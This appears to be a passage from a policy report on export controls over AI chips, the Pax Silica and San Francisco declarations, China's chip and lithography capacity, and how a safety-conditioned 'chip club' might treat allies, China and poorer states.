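| October 2022 | Requires licences for the fastest chips; Nvidia designs a version for China with slower connections |
| October 2023 | Tightens the limits to cover that version; Nvidia designs the weaker H20 |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20 as well |
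| July and August 2025 | Lets H20 sales resume, in return for 15 percent of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Agrees to sales of the H200, in return for 25 percent |
| January 2026 | Replaces the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips such as the H200 |
| November 2026 | Restricts the use of chips abroad by companies headquartered in China |

An H200 is more than six times as powerful as an H20 by the US government's measure of processing performance. The January rule caps sales of each type of chip to China at half the volume American customers buy. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects its 25 percent as an import tariff when chips made in Taiwan enter the United States for testing on their way to China.

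Stanciuc reads the H200 decision as a policy of keeping a "moving gap". Early in Biden's presidency, Washington wanted to stay four or five years ahead of China in chips. The gap is now between six and 18 months, and sales of the older generation help pay for the next one. Allies have reason to find this unfair, because Washington relaxed its limits on an American company's product while pressing the Dutch to restrict ASML further. TSMC and the Korean memory makers can earn something from H200 sales, but ASML gets no such direct compensation for the machines it can't sell.

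Many in Congress want tighter limits. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China much as it can block arms sales. In *Nvidia's Huang concedes chips reached China, on the record*, Linford (2026) writes that as lawmakers pressed to add chip curbs to the defence bill, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged under oath reports of chip smuggling, after a denial in 2025.

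### Who has joined Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025. The first seven countries to sign its declaration were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* also names the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates as signatories that day, but those two only attended the summit and joined later.

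Qatar and the Emirates signed the Pax Silica declaration in January 2026, and India signed in February. *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) reports that the European Commission signed for the European Union on 25 June, when Washington hosted a second summit. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reported nine new parties at the summit, while MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reported ten for that week. ITIF counted 25 signatories by August.

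Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. The difference from ITIF's figure is probably Taiwan, which attended the first summit as a guest, along with the European Union, Canada and the OECD. In January 2026 the unofficial representative offices of Taiwan and the United States signed a separate joint statement in which Taiwan endorsed the declaration. Taiwan depends on Washington for its connection to the group, as it does for its nuclear inspections.

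Pax Silica's membership has also moved away from the original idea. Stanciuc reported that US officials compared it to the G7, as a platform for those who control the most advanced steps of production, and said India was absent because it lacked such capabilities. India joined within weeks. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* lists Costa Rica, Norway and the Philippines among the members, none of which controls a chokepoint in AI chips. A club built to withhold chips would not need them as members, though they may be useful partners in minerals, energy or assembly.

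### What the declaration commits them to

The declaration that accompanies the *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2025) creates no binding duties. The copy is less than two pages long, and in it the signatories "affirm", "recognize", "believe", "encourage" and "seek". Their firmest promises are that they "intend" to strengthen security cooperation and "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to AI technology.

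The text contains no AI safety condition. It calls trustworthy systems essential to security and prosperity but sets no standard for them and requires no tests of AI models. A government could sign without having any law on frontier AI.

The declaration also doesn't establish common licensing, and the word "export" does not appear in it. The signatories stress the importance of cooperating to enforce their "respective policies" on sensitive technologies, which leaves each country with its own controls. The declaration has no secretariat, voting rule, test for admission, or procedure for suspending or expelling a member. If a signatory began selling AI chips to everyone, the others could complain, but they would have no agreed response under the declaration.

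The promise of access for trusted partners is the part most like a club, because members can share advanced technology with each other and, by implication, keep it from others. But the signatories never define "trusted", so in practice the supplier decides who qualifies. Under the certificate that Trager and colleagues propose, a rejected country would at least know what to change.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* has been published in two versions. The one NE Global printed is sharper, referring to "coercive dependencies" and to control by "countries or entities of concern". The Japanese copy refers instead to "excessive dependencies" and does not mention such countries. The Lithuanian government's copy has the same wording as Japan's, so governments probably signed the milder text, and the sharper one may be an earlier draft. Either way, several of Washington's partners have signed a text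 that does not single out an adversary.

### The AI Opportunity Statement

At the June summit, 35 countries also signed a separate statement, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The signatories support "pro-innovation" regulation, hope to expand access to compute and say they will explore exporting their AI technology together. They set no safety condition in this statement either.

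MLex summarises the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policy over strict regulation. That slightly overstates the text, which does not mention strict rules and would not stop a signatory from testing frontier models. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, was more explicit than the text. According to New India Abroad, he said "We believe in AI opportunity, not AI trepidation" and promised that the United States would resist burdensome regulation from abroad. A safety club would need him to ask partners for more regulation, at least of the most powerful models.

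### The San Francisco Declaration

The declaration that ten countries signed on 15 November 2026 goes further in one respect, by giving the participants a shared description of what they want to protect. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that this covers technologies whose theft or illicit transfer could give hostile actors a military or economic advantage, as well as infrastructure such as ports, power grids and data networks. The description could become the start of a common control list.

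The danger it describes, though, is that technology will reach the wrong hands, which does not cover a model that behaves dangerously in the hands of its own developer. One of the five proposed working groups will deal with security and resilience and could in principle take up AI safety, but its announced purpose does not include this. Radar Digital notes that specific measures will depend on later decisions by the participants.

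The list of signatories is also missing three of the six places that hold the main chokepoints.

| | Joined the US in controlling tools in 2023 | Chip 4 talks | Pax Silica Declaration | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Led the effort | Yes | Founding signatory | Signed |
| Japan | Yes | Yes | Founding signatory | Signed |
| South Korea | No | Yes | Founding signatory | Signed |
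| Taiwan | No | Yes | Endorsed it separately | Did not sign |
| Netherlands | Yes | No | Joined later | Did not sign |
| Germany | No | No | Through the European Union | Did not sign |

Only Japan and the United States appear in every column. The countries that signed in San Francisco could cut off memory and many chipmaking tools under their own laws, but they would need American law to stop TSMC or ASML.

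Money and practical benefits have been slow to come. The State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much Congress had provided or the department had spent. Bean sees few tangible results so far and reports that critics call the group unfocused, non-binding and centred on the United States, but he still considers it the best-placed forum of its kind.

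The project most relevant to a chip club is a cargo-checking system that would begin in Panama, with up to $50 million from the State Department. It would combine customs and shipping records with cryptographic verification of shipments, and clear qualifying cargo faster. Bean thinks such tracking could help enforce export controls on AI chips. A club needs benefits it can withhold from outsiders. The system's operators can withhold faster clearance, but no government would rewrite its AI laws to get it.

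### Selling widely or restricting supply

Officials and legislators in Washington disagree about what American control of chips is for. Those who favour selling widely argue that every data centre built on American chips keeps a customer away from Chinese suppliers and helps pay for the next generation of chips. Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative* reports that Helberg defended certain Nvidia sales to China while presenting Pax Silica, arguing that winning the AI race requires spreading technology as well as inventing it. Those who favour restriction, including supporters of the AI Overwatch Act, answer that advanced chips strengthen China's armed forces and AI companies regardless of who profits from the sale.

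The argument for selling chips widely depends largely on whether buyers come to rely on them. Stanciuc doubts that China would, because Chinese companies build systems that can use several suppliers' chips and can move to a different design within months. A smaller country without its own chip designers would find it harder to switch, so the argument is stronger for Indonesia or Brazil than for China, where the stakes are highest.

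For a safety club to work, outsiders must want its chips and have few substitutes, which is an argument for selling widely to countries that comply. Suppliers must also be willing to stop selling, which is hard for a government that counts success in exports or takes a share of the revenue. A club therefore needs to make sales conditional on safety. Pax Silica has a similar arrangement, but its condition is alignment with Washington. Stanciuc describes a division between allies, who are part of the supply chain and get priority in a crisis, and clients, who may buy on terms the United States sets.

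### What the allies want

The Dutch government mainly wants control over its own licences, as its opposition to the MATCH Act shows. ASML wants stable rules and access to the Chinese market. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in 2024 that the American case for further restrictions was becoming more about economics than security. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the later H200 sales made his claim more plausible.

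South Korean firms care most about the factories they already own in China. Samsung makes much of its flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes much of its DRAM in Wuxi. In 2022, Washington gave both firms permission to keep bringing in American tools for one year. It made this indefinite in 2023, announced in August 2025 that it would withdraw the permission, and then granted licences for 2026 alone. A chip factory takes years to pay for itself, so a one-year licence is a poor basis for investment.

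Japan has been the most willing partner. In a joint statement with the United States just before the first Pax Silica summit, it welcomed the initiative and called economic security an indispensable part of the alliance. But Tokyo Electron earned roughly two-fifths of its revenue in China in the year to March 2025, and Japanese ministers presented the 2023 controls as aimed at no particular country. A club that applied one safety test to everyone would suit Japan better than an openly anti-Chinese one.

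All three governments have watched Washington change its mind about export controls. Apart from the H20 and the Diffusion Framework, the clearest case is a September 2025 rule that extended US restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. The rule covered Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch chipmaker. The day after it appeared, the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia's management, citing mismanagement rather than American pressure. China then blocked exports from the company's Chinese plant. In November Washington suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with Beijing, leaving the Dutch to settle their own dispute with China.

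Such reversals discourage allies from making binding commitments. Suppose an ally gives up $3 billion in sales a year by joining a restriction. The added security is worth $5 billion a year to the ally while the United States observes the same restriction, but only $1 billion a year once the United States starts selling. If there is a 20 percent chance each year that the United States abandons the policy for good, the ally can expect to gain in each of the first three years and lose in each year after that. Over ten years, it would lose about $6 billion on average. Joining would still be worthwhile if the ally could leave as soon as the United States did.

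On these numbers, a sensible ally would accept an informal understanding like the one of 2023 but refuse a ten-year treaty that the United States could ignore. Before signing such a treaty, it would need some assurance that American policy will last, and an act of Congress would be harder to reverse than a Commerce Department rule. The AI Overwatch Act would do more than the MATCH Act to persuade the Dutch, South Korean and Japanese governments that they would not be restricting sales alone, because it would limit the president's freedom to approve sales. The MATCH Act would mostly put pressure on the allies.

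## Could China defeat the club, or belong to it?

Even if Washington and its allies came to trust each other's promises, China could defeat a chip club by getting enough computing power without the club's consent, or by making membership so damaging to suppliers that they gave it up. Its ability to do either also affects whether the founders would do better to invite it in.

### How many chips China can make

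Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million AI chips from Nvidia. The gap in computing power is much wider because each Ascend chip is weaker. The newest, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. On paper, Huawei's 2026 output would have the processing power of 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's that of 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

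High-bandwidth memory is the main bottleneck. Epoch AI's central estimate divides this year's Ascend chips by where their memory comes from:

| Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably made in China | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled earlier or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

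About a third of the chips therefore depend on memory that a club would withhold. Chinese firms stockpiled most of this memory before US controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its 2028 output would equal about a million H100s, or 1 percent of Nvidia's. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as China could supply would raise that to 11 percent, but the memory would cost more than $40 billion.

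China's memory makers are improving quickly, but so is Nvidia. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and each gigabyte supports 2.7 times as much computing, so Nvidia's memory supports nearly 200 times as much computing in total. By 2028 Nvidia has only 11 times as much memory, but each gigabyte supports 9 times as much computing, so the total is still about 100 times Huawei's. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia produces in 2028.

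The same gap is visible in data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 percent of the computing power of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the campus will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, when a building full of Ascend 950s should open. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes China's rapid construction of power stations, which makes it easier to run inefficient chips but does not make up for a shortage of chips.

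Seven percent of Colossus 2 is still a lot of compute. At the rate given in the first section, 81,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in under ten weeks. A run of that size was large enough to worry the US government in 2023. Horinger would take longer in practice, because Huawei's software uses each chip less efficiently and the campus probably serves many customers.

Chinese developers have found it easier to run models on Huawei's chips than to train them. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Ascend 950s were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). When DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model on Ascend chips, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. This may be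 changing. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 domestic chips. But CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* finds that developers still prefer Nvidia for training. A club would therefore have more influence over China's next models than over its use of existing ones.

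### Chinese lithography

China's factories cannot match TSMC without better lithography machines. The Straits Times (July 2026), in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools*, cited a source as saying that China had begun to mass-produce immersion DUV machines, the most advanced type after EUV. China plans to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (TrendForce, 2026). *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares those five with ASML's 130 a year.

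EUV is much further off. In early 2025 China finished a prototype that generates EUV light but had not produced a working chip. TrendForce reports that the bank UBS expects Chinese immersion DUV machines in high volume within two to five years, but no Chinese EUV machine within ten. Specialists interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) also doubt that China can build a viable one in that time. One suspects that Beijing publicises prototypes partly to persuade Washington that US restrictions are pointless.

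AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* forecasts later dates based on ASML's history. It estimates that China's EUV prototype is about as advanced as the machines ASML was demonstrating in 2006 or 2008. TSMC began commercial production of 5-nanometre chips with EUV in 2020, 12 to 14 years later, so the same pace would bring China to that stage in 2037 or 2039. A similar calculation puts large-scale production of 7-nanometre chips with Chinese DUV machines between 2033 and 2036. UBS's date for DUV is earlier partly because it defines the milestone differently, since a toolmaker can ship many machines before a factory gets good results from them.

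A single precedent is a weak basis for a forecast. China knows which of ASML's approaches worked, has hired former ASML engineers and can take apart older ASML machines. AI may also speed up the research, perhaps greatly. But Chinese firms have under 1 percent of the market even for DUV photoresists, and one missing material can hold up the whole process. These forecasts suggest that lithography would give a club leverage into the 2030s, longer than memory would.

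### Smuggled and rented chips

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled AI chips. CNAS estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand into China in 2024, most likely 140,000. Renting chips abroad became the more popular route after the United States cracked down about a year ago, according to Parekh's newsletter article *AI* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Information and The New York Times.

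The amount of compute China rents is also unknown. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that if cloud companies track the figure, they do not publish it or appear to share it with the US government. Some developers rent most of their compute. Parekh reports that Moonshot, one of China's leading AI companies, got the vast majority of its Nvidia computing power from data centres outside China and used it to train its Kimi K3 model. Moonshot has since dropped a planned $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia. The US rule of November 2026 should reduce such rentals, though proxies can still sign leases. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also makes it harder for chip designers without US approval to have AI chips made at foreign factories. Huawei had obtained processors from TSMC this way.

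Chinese developers have also trained their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. In October 2026, researchers at DeepSeek estimated that the best Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones, and that the gap could grow to nine months if American companies stopped distillation completely. A chip club could not stop distillation, because the technique requires only access to a finished model.

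### Doing more with fewer chips

Better algorithms shorten the delay that a chip shortage causes. Suppose a Chinese developer has a twenty-fifth of an American rival's compute, roughly the ratio between Huawei's output and Nvidia's. According to estimates cited earlier, the compute in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, the Chinese developer would need about 28 months to match its rival's present compute. If better algorithms also roughly triple what each unit of compute can do each year, it could match its rival's present model in about 15 months.

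If DeepSeek's researchers are right, the real gap is even shorter. Smuggling, renting and distillation probably account for much of the difference. Chip output is also only a rough guide to what one developer can use, since Nvidia sells its chips to customers worldwide and a Chinese company can concentrate its chips on a single model.

Training a model across many sites mainly makes the chips harder to find. Normally all the chips in a training run exchange results after every step, so they need very fast connections and usually share a site. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets groups of chips work separately for hundreds of steps before combining their results. In the original experiments with small models, eight groups did as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. If the method works for frontier models, a developer could divide 80,000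 chips among 40 sites. Each site would draw about 2.5 megawatts, which would not stand out in an industrial area.

The developer would still need 80,000 chips, so a limit on how many a country can import would still be effective. Inspectors who look for unusually large buildings would have more trouble, and a registry of individual chips would matter more.

### Do controls delay China or speed it up?

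The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that export controls work because China cannot replace the chips it is not allowed to buy. It calculates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce domestically before 2028 or 2029. An article in American Affairs describes how the controls also push China to develop its own hardware. Huawei leads a network of thousands of affiliated companies that competes with China's older toolmakers to build a complete domestic supply chain, and the need to replace American AI hardware now drives much of this work.

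Controls seem to speed up substitution most where a Chinese product was already nearly good enough. Chinese makers of etching, deposition and cleaning tools have sold far more since the controls began, according to AI Futures Project. YMTC, a memory maker, got about half its equipment from American suppliers before 2022 and is now moving towards factories with mostly Chinese tools. In lithography, where domestic machines were much worse, Chinese chipmakers kept using ASML's whenever they could.

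China was working to build its own chip industry well before the 2022 controls, which complicates the comparison. It founded its main lithography company in 2002 and announced "Made in China 2025" in 2015. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* adds that heavy state spending on chip technology often goes to fragmented or duplicate projects, so a larger budget is poor evidence of faster progress. The controls also had gaps. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* found that the share of each major foreign toolmaker's sales going to Chinese state-owned companies more than doubled between 2022 and 2024. Chinese factories spent much of that time stocking up on foreign tools, so the effect of doing without them is only starting to show.

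The coming year should be a better test, because the stockpile of foreign memory is running out. If Huawei's production falls back to what Chinese memory can support, the controls are still causing delay. If it rises well above Epoch AI's forecast, China has found a substitute sooner than expected. That would show the controls caused this only if Chinese firms had also improved faster in high-bandwidth memory than in ordinary memory, which they can buy freely.

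Beijing now appears to want self-sufficiency in chips whatever Washington allows. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia had halted even its licensed sales, and Parekh notes that Beijing had been blocking Nvidia imports and pressing companies to buy Chinese. These events suggest that the switch to domestic chips does not depend on US export controls. Data on what Chinese companies buy when they have a choice would help test this. If they choose domestic chips only where foreign ones are banned, controls are driving the switch, and lifting them might slow it.

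On present evidence, export controls will probably reduce China's computing power on balance until at least 2028, while helping it build a chip industry that depends less on foreigners in the 2030s. A club would therefore have several years to use its leverage. But access to chips works as a reward only if Beijing wants them, and in 2026 it refused some of them.

### Retaliation

China has its own chokepoints. It refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets, and produces nearly all gallium and most germanium, which go into specialised chips and optical equipment. It has used them repeatedly in answer to foreign restrictions:

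- In July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its controls on lithography machines, China announced licences for exports of gallium and germanium.
- In December 2024 it banned sales of both metals to the United States, one day after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory.
- In April 2025, in response to US tariffs, it required licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Ford had to close a car plant in Chicago for a week in May because it ran short of magnets.
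- In October 2025, shortly after Washington extended its blacklists to subsidiaries, China announced licences for foreign-made goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. Officials would review uses in advanced chips case by case.

The October rule worked much like America's foreign direct product rule. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff, but at the end of the month the two governments agreed a truce. China suspended the October rule for a year, and the United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries for the same period. China also paused its ban on gallium and germanium but kept its April licensing requirements.

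Beijing got Washington to withdraw a new restriction, but the main controls on chips and chipmaking machines survived. A club should expect the strongest pressure when it announces new terms, before members are used to them.

The direct cost of losing a mineral can be small. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports would reduce American output by $3.4 billion, less than half of what Nvidia expected to lose in one quarter from export controls. Losing rare earths can do more damage, because carmakers cannot finish a car without the magnets made from them. The losses also fall on industries that gain nothing from the club and will lobby against it. In the earlier example, staying in the club was worth $18 billion a year to a supplier and cost it $15 billion in lost sales, so retaliation costing it more than $3 billion a year would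 make it leave.

China could also single out one member. In 2010 it held back rare earths from Japan during a dispute over a fishing boat. Members could respond with shared stockpiles and a promise to compensate any member China targeted, but the Pax Silica declaration contains no such promise.

To depend less on China after the 2010 episode, Japan's government paid for mines abroad, recycling and substitutes. Over the following decade, China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90 percent to about 60 percent, which left Japan less vulnerable but still dependent. Lithography machines are much harder to replace than mines, so the club's leverage over China might last longer than China's leverage over Japan.

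### A core of allies

The supplier states could found the club without China. This would be the fastest way to start, because they would not have to negotiate with a rival or show it their data centres. Chinese developers would have fewer chips but would be under no obligation to use them safely.

A lead of three to nine months over China would limit how cautious the members could be. They could require two months of testing before a developer released a model and stay ahead, but if they stopped frontier training for several years, China would overtake them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

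### A core with stated terms for China

The founders could instead publish the conditions for China to join. China might have to require safety tests by law, register its large computing clusters and admit inspectors. Some of this would build on existing practice. China already makes companies submit public chatbots for a security assessment, though that assessment deals largely with political content.

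Inspection would be the hard part. Cottier and Bye could find Horinger from space, but their 90 percent confidence range for its computing power runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s. A club could not enforce a limit with an estimate that imprecise, so inspectors would have to go inside. China would want similar access to American sites, and both governments would worry about spying.

The two sides may also want to trade different things. The club would prefer to offer chips, because it could deliver them in batches and stop if China broke the rules. Beijing has been discouraging imports of foreign chips and would probably value lithography machines more, but an EUV machine, once delivered, would help end the club's leverage permanently. Spare parts and repairs for the ASML machines already in China might suit both sides, because they are useful to Chinese chipmakers and suppliers could cut them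 off later. The MATCH Act, however, would ban much of this support outright.

Even an offer that Beijing refused could make the club's safety purpose more credible to members such as Japan, which prefers rules that name no country. But publishing the terms would achieve little if Congress made clear that it would never let China in.

### A core founded by the United States and China

In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, drafted an agreement that would make the United States and China the first members of an executive council. Other powerful states, or states with special leverage over AI, might join later. The researchers believe that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably lead to human extinction, so they propose to halt progress towards it, perhaps for decades.

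The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. The limit is strict, since DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times what the ban would allow. Members would find existing chips, track new ones from the factory and move every sizeable cluster into a monitored facility. The two powers could also use their own intelligence to check on each other.

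Limits on chips alone would not be enough for long, because better algorithms would let each permitted training run produce a more capable model. The draft therefore also restricts research that advances towards superintelligence or would make violations harder to detect. It proposes interviews and whistleblower protection to help check compliance with these restrictions, but a small team with a new idea is much harder to find than a data centre.

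In this design, Washington and Beijing would mainly count chips, and neither would have to earn them from the other. Members would still deny chips and chipmaking inputs to states that stayed out. Most of those inputs come from Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Germany, none of which would be on the council at first. Washington and Beijing would need these suppliers to enforce rules that the suppliers had not written, and Taiwan would have to accept that China had helped write them.

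The researchers concede that the agreement would give up America's lead, could leak sensitive information and lacks political support, but they argue that racing is worse. The case for their design depends on how much time safety requires. A club of allies can give developers a few extra months for better tests, but if they need years, no arrangement that leaves out China can provide them. The United States would then have to give up its lead in exchange for China accepting limits, and do so while it is still ahead.

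### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have begun to talk about AI, but on a far smaller scale. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control", as Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

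The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes that promise, according to Voice of America.

None of these reported commitments covers chips. Washington kept setting chip policy by itself, and its new limits on rented compute took effect the same month. An incident channel could still help any of the three cores, since the two governments would need a way to ask about a suspicious training run before either accused the other of cheating.

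## What would the club offer states without chips?

Most countries control no chokepoint in the chip supply and have no frontier developer to regulate. A club would still want them as members, because a careless developer could move to any of them and rules that only a few rich suppliers support are easier to defy. The club would have to tailor its offer to what each government can bargain with.

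### What outsiders can bargain with

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have capital, cheap energy and large building plans. In May 2025 the Emirates and the United States announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which could power up to four million H100s. Without the club's chips, most of the campus would stand empty, since Huawei's entire 2026 output would fill less than a quarter of it.

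In return for accepting a club's rules, a Gulf government could ask for large chip deliveries, ownership of its data centres and computing time for its own developers. It could also offer suppliers the money they want for new data centres. So far, though, the Emirates have got chips through diplomacy. In 2026 the United States relaxed its chip curbs on them after their support in the Iran conflict, according to a news item listed beside MITSMR Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. A buyer that can get chips through diplomacy has little reason to admit a club's inspectors.

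India and Brazil can offer large markets. India has been refused technology before. The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* reports that in 1987 the Pentagon argued that selling India a supercomputer would threaten national security, and that the Commerce Department eventually licensed a mid-powered Cray. By 1991 a new Indian government centre had built its own supercomputer. India could not replace Nvidia's chips as quickly. Losing them would hurt its model developers most, while other companies could keep using foreign models over the internet. India could ask for chip factories, technology transfer and a vote on the rules. It might also seek an exception, as it did from the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

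Brazil's data centres would lose chips too, but its legislature is further along with AI law than those of several G7 countries, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. A club that judged countries by their AI rules might therefore suit Brazil better than the US licence requirement of November 2026, which is based on the risk that chips will be diverted.

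Malaysia hosts data centres and does about 13 percent of the world's chip testing and packaging. Many of its data centres serve foreign customers, who could move elsewhere if the chips stopped coming, taking investment and jobs with them. Malaysia would mainly want licences that last as long as a data centre takes to build and fill. In return, it can help with enforcement, and in July 2025 it began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips.

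The Philippines shows what a host country can get without promising anything on AI safety. It joined Pax Silica in April 2026, and the State Department announced plans for a 16-square-kilometre industrial zone there. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* reports that a Philippine Senate hearing in August was told the project should create about 200,000 jobs and attract $70 billion of investment over ten years. These figures are hopes, but a safety club would still have to compete with them.

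Refusing chips to a poor country with few data centres would do it little harm at present. Only 37 percent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023 (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*), and electricity is often unreliable. These states' main asset is their number, because a club needs many of them to sign if it wants its standard to look fair. In return, they could ask for internet connections, training and cheap access to models. Some are also active regulators. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers among the twenty jurisdictions in the *Mapping* study.

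All these governments have to deal with foreign models whose developers they can neither license nor tax. Outside the European Union, none of the twenty legally requires developers to evaluate their models. A club could require its own members' developers to run evaluations, and could share the results and any accident reports with every country that joined. This would cost far less than supplying chips. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* summarises the views of the analyst Anton Leicht, who doubts that states without frontier developers can constrain foreign ones, because Washington regards control over American AI as a strategic necessity. He advises these states to regulate how companies use AI at home. A club would give them more than that only if the United States agreed to be bound by it.

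### Rules written by a few

Critics of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty object that it permanently divides the world into haves and have-nots. It recognises countries as nuclear-weapon states only if they tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, so no other country can qualify. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, called this "nuclear apartheid" in Foreign Affairs. Dennis and colleagues note that countries accepted the treaty's restrictions to make the world safer, but that resentment of the inequality has grown.

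The Cairo Review draws on three philosophers to argue that American chip controls may be unjust to developing countries, and a chip club could face the same complaint. Aaron James holds that trade must offer fair gains to everyone who takes part, and the controls may further disadvantage countries that are already behind. Laura Valentini argues that economic structures that coerce people must be justifiable to them. Charles Beitz argues that economic interdependence creates duties of justice, which would require countries to share fairly any resource they all need.

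A club could answer James's argument with aid or lighter duties for poor members, and Beitz's depends on AI chips becoming as essential as energy or water. Valentini's argument is the most troubling because coercion is built into the club's design. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could restrict a technology that markets would otherwise spread, then offer to ease the restriction in exchange for an agreement that mainly protects their lead. Apart from the motive, a chip club would work in much the same way.

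Few of the countries affected have had much say so far. A United Nations report that Dennis and colleagues cite examined seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that the G7 countries took part in all seven, while 118 countries took part in none. Chinasa Okolo and Mubarak Raji have documented how international AI governance neglects the priorities of poorer countries. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

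A country's consent to join the club counts for less if refusing means losing access to chips it could otherwise buy, even though supporters can answer that nobody has to join. Consent would count for more if the club didn't restrict small orders, because a country could then refuse to join and still equip its hospitals and universities. O'Keefe would go further and put likely aid recipients "in the driver's seat" when the club decides what its members owe them.

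Open entry is a better answer. Unlike the nuclear treaty, it would let any country earn access by passing the same test that the founders would have to pass. But only the suppliers would have chips to withhold. If an American developer broke the rules, Kenya could complain but not punish anyone. Equal terms would therefore require an independent judge and a promise by the other suppliers to act on its findings, even against the United States.

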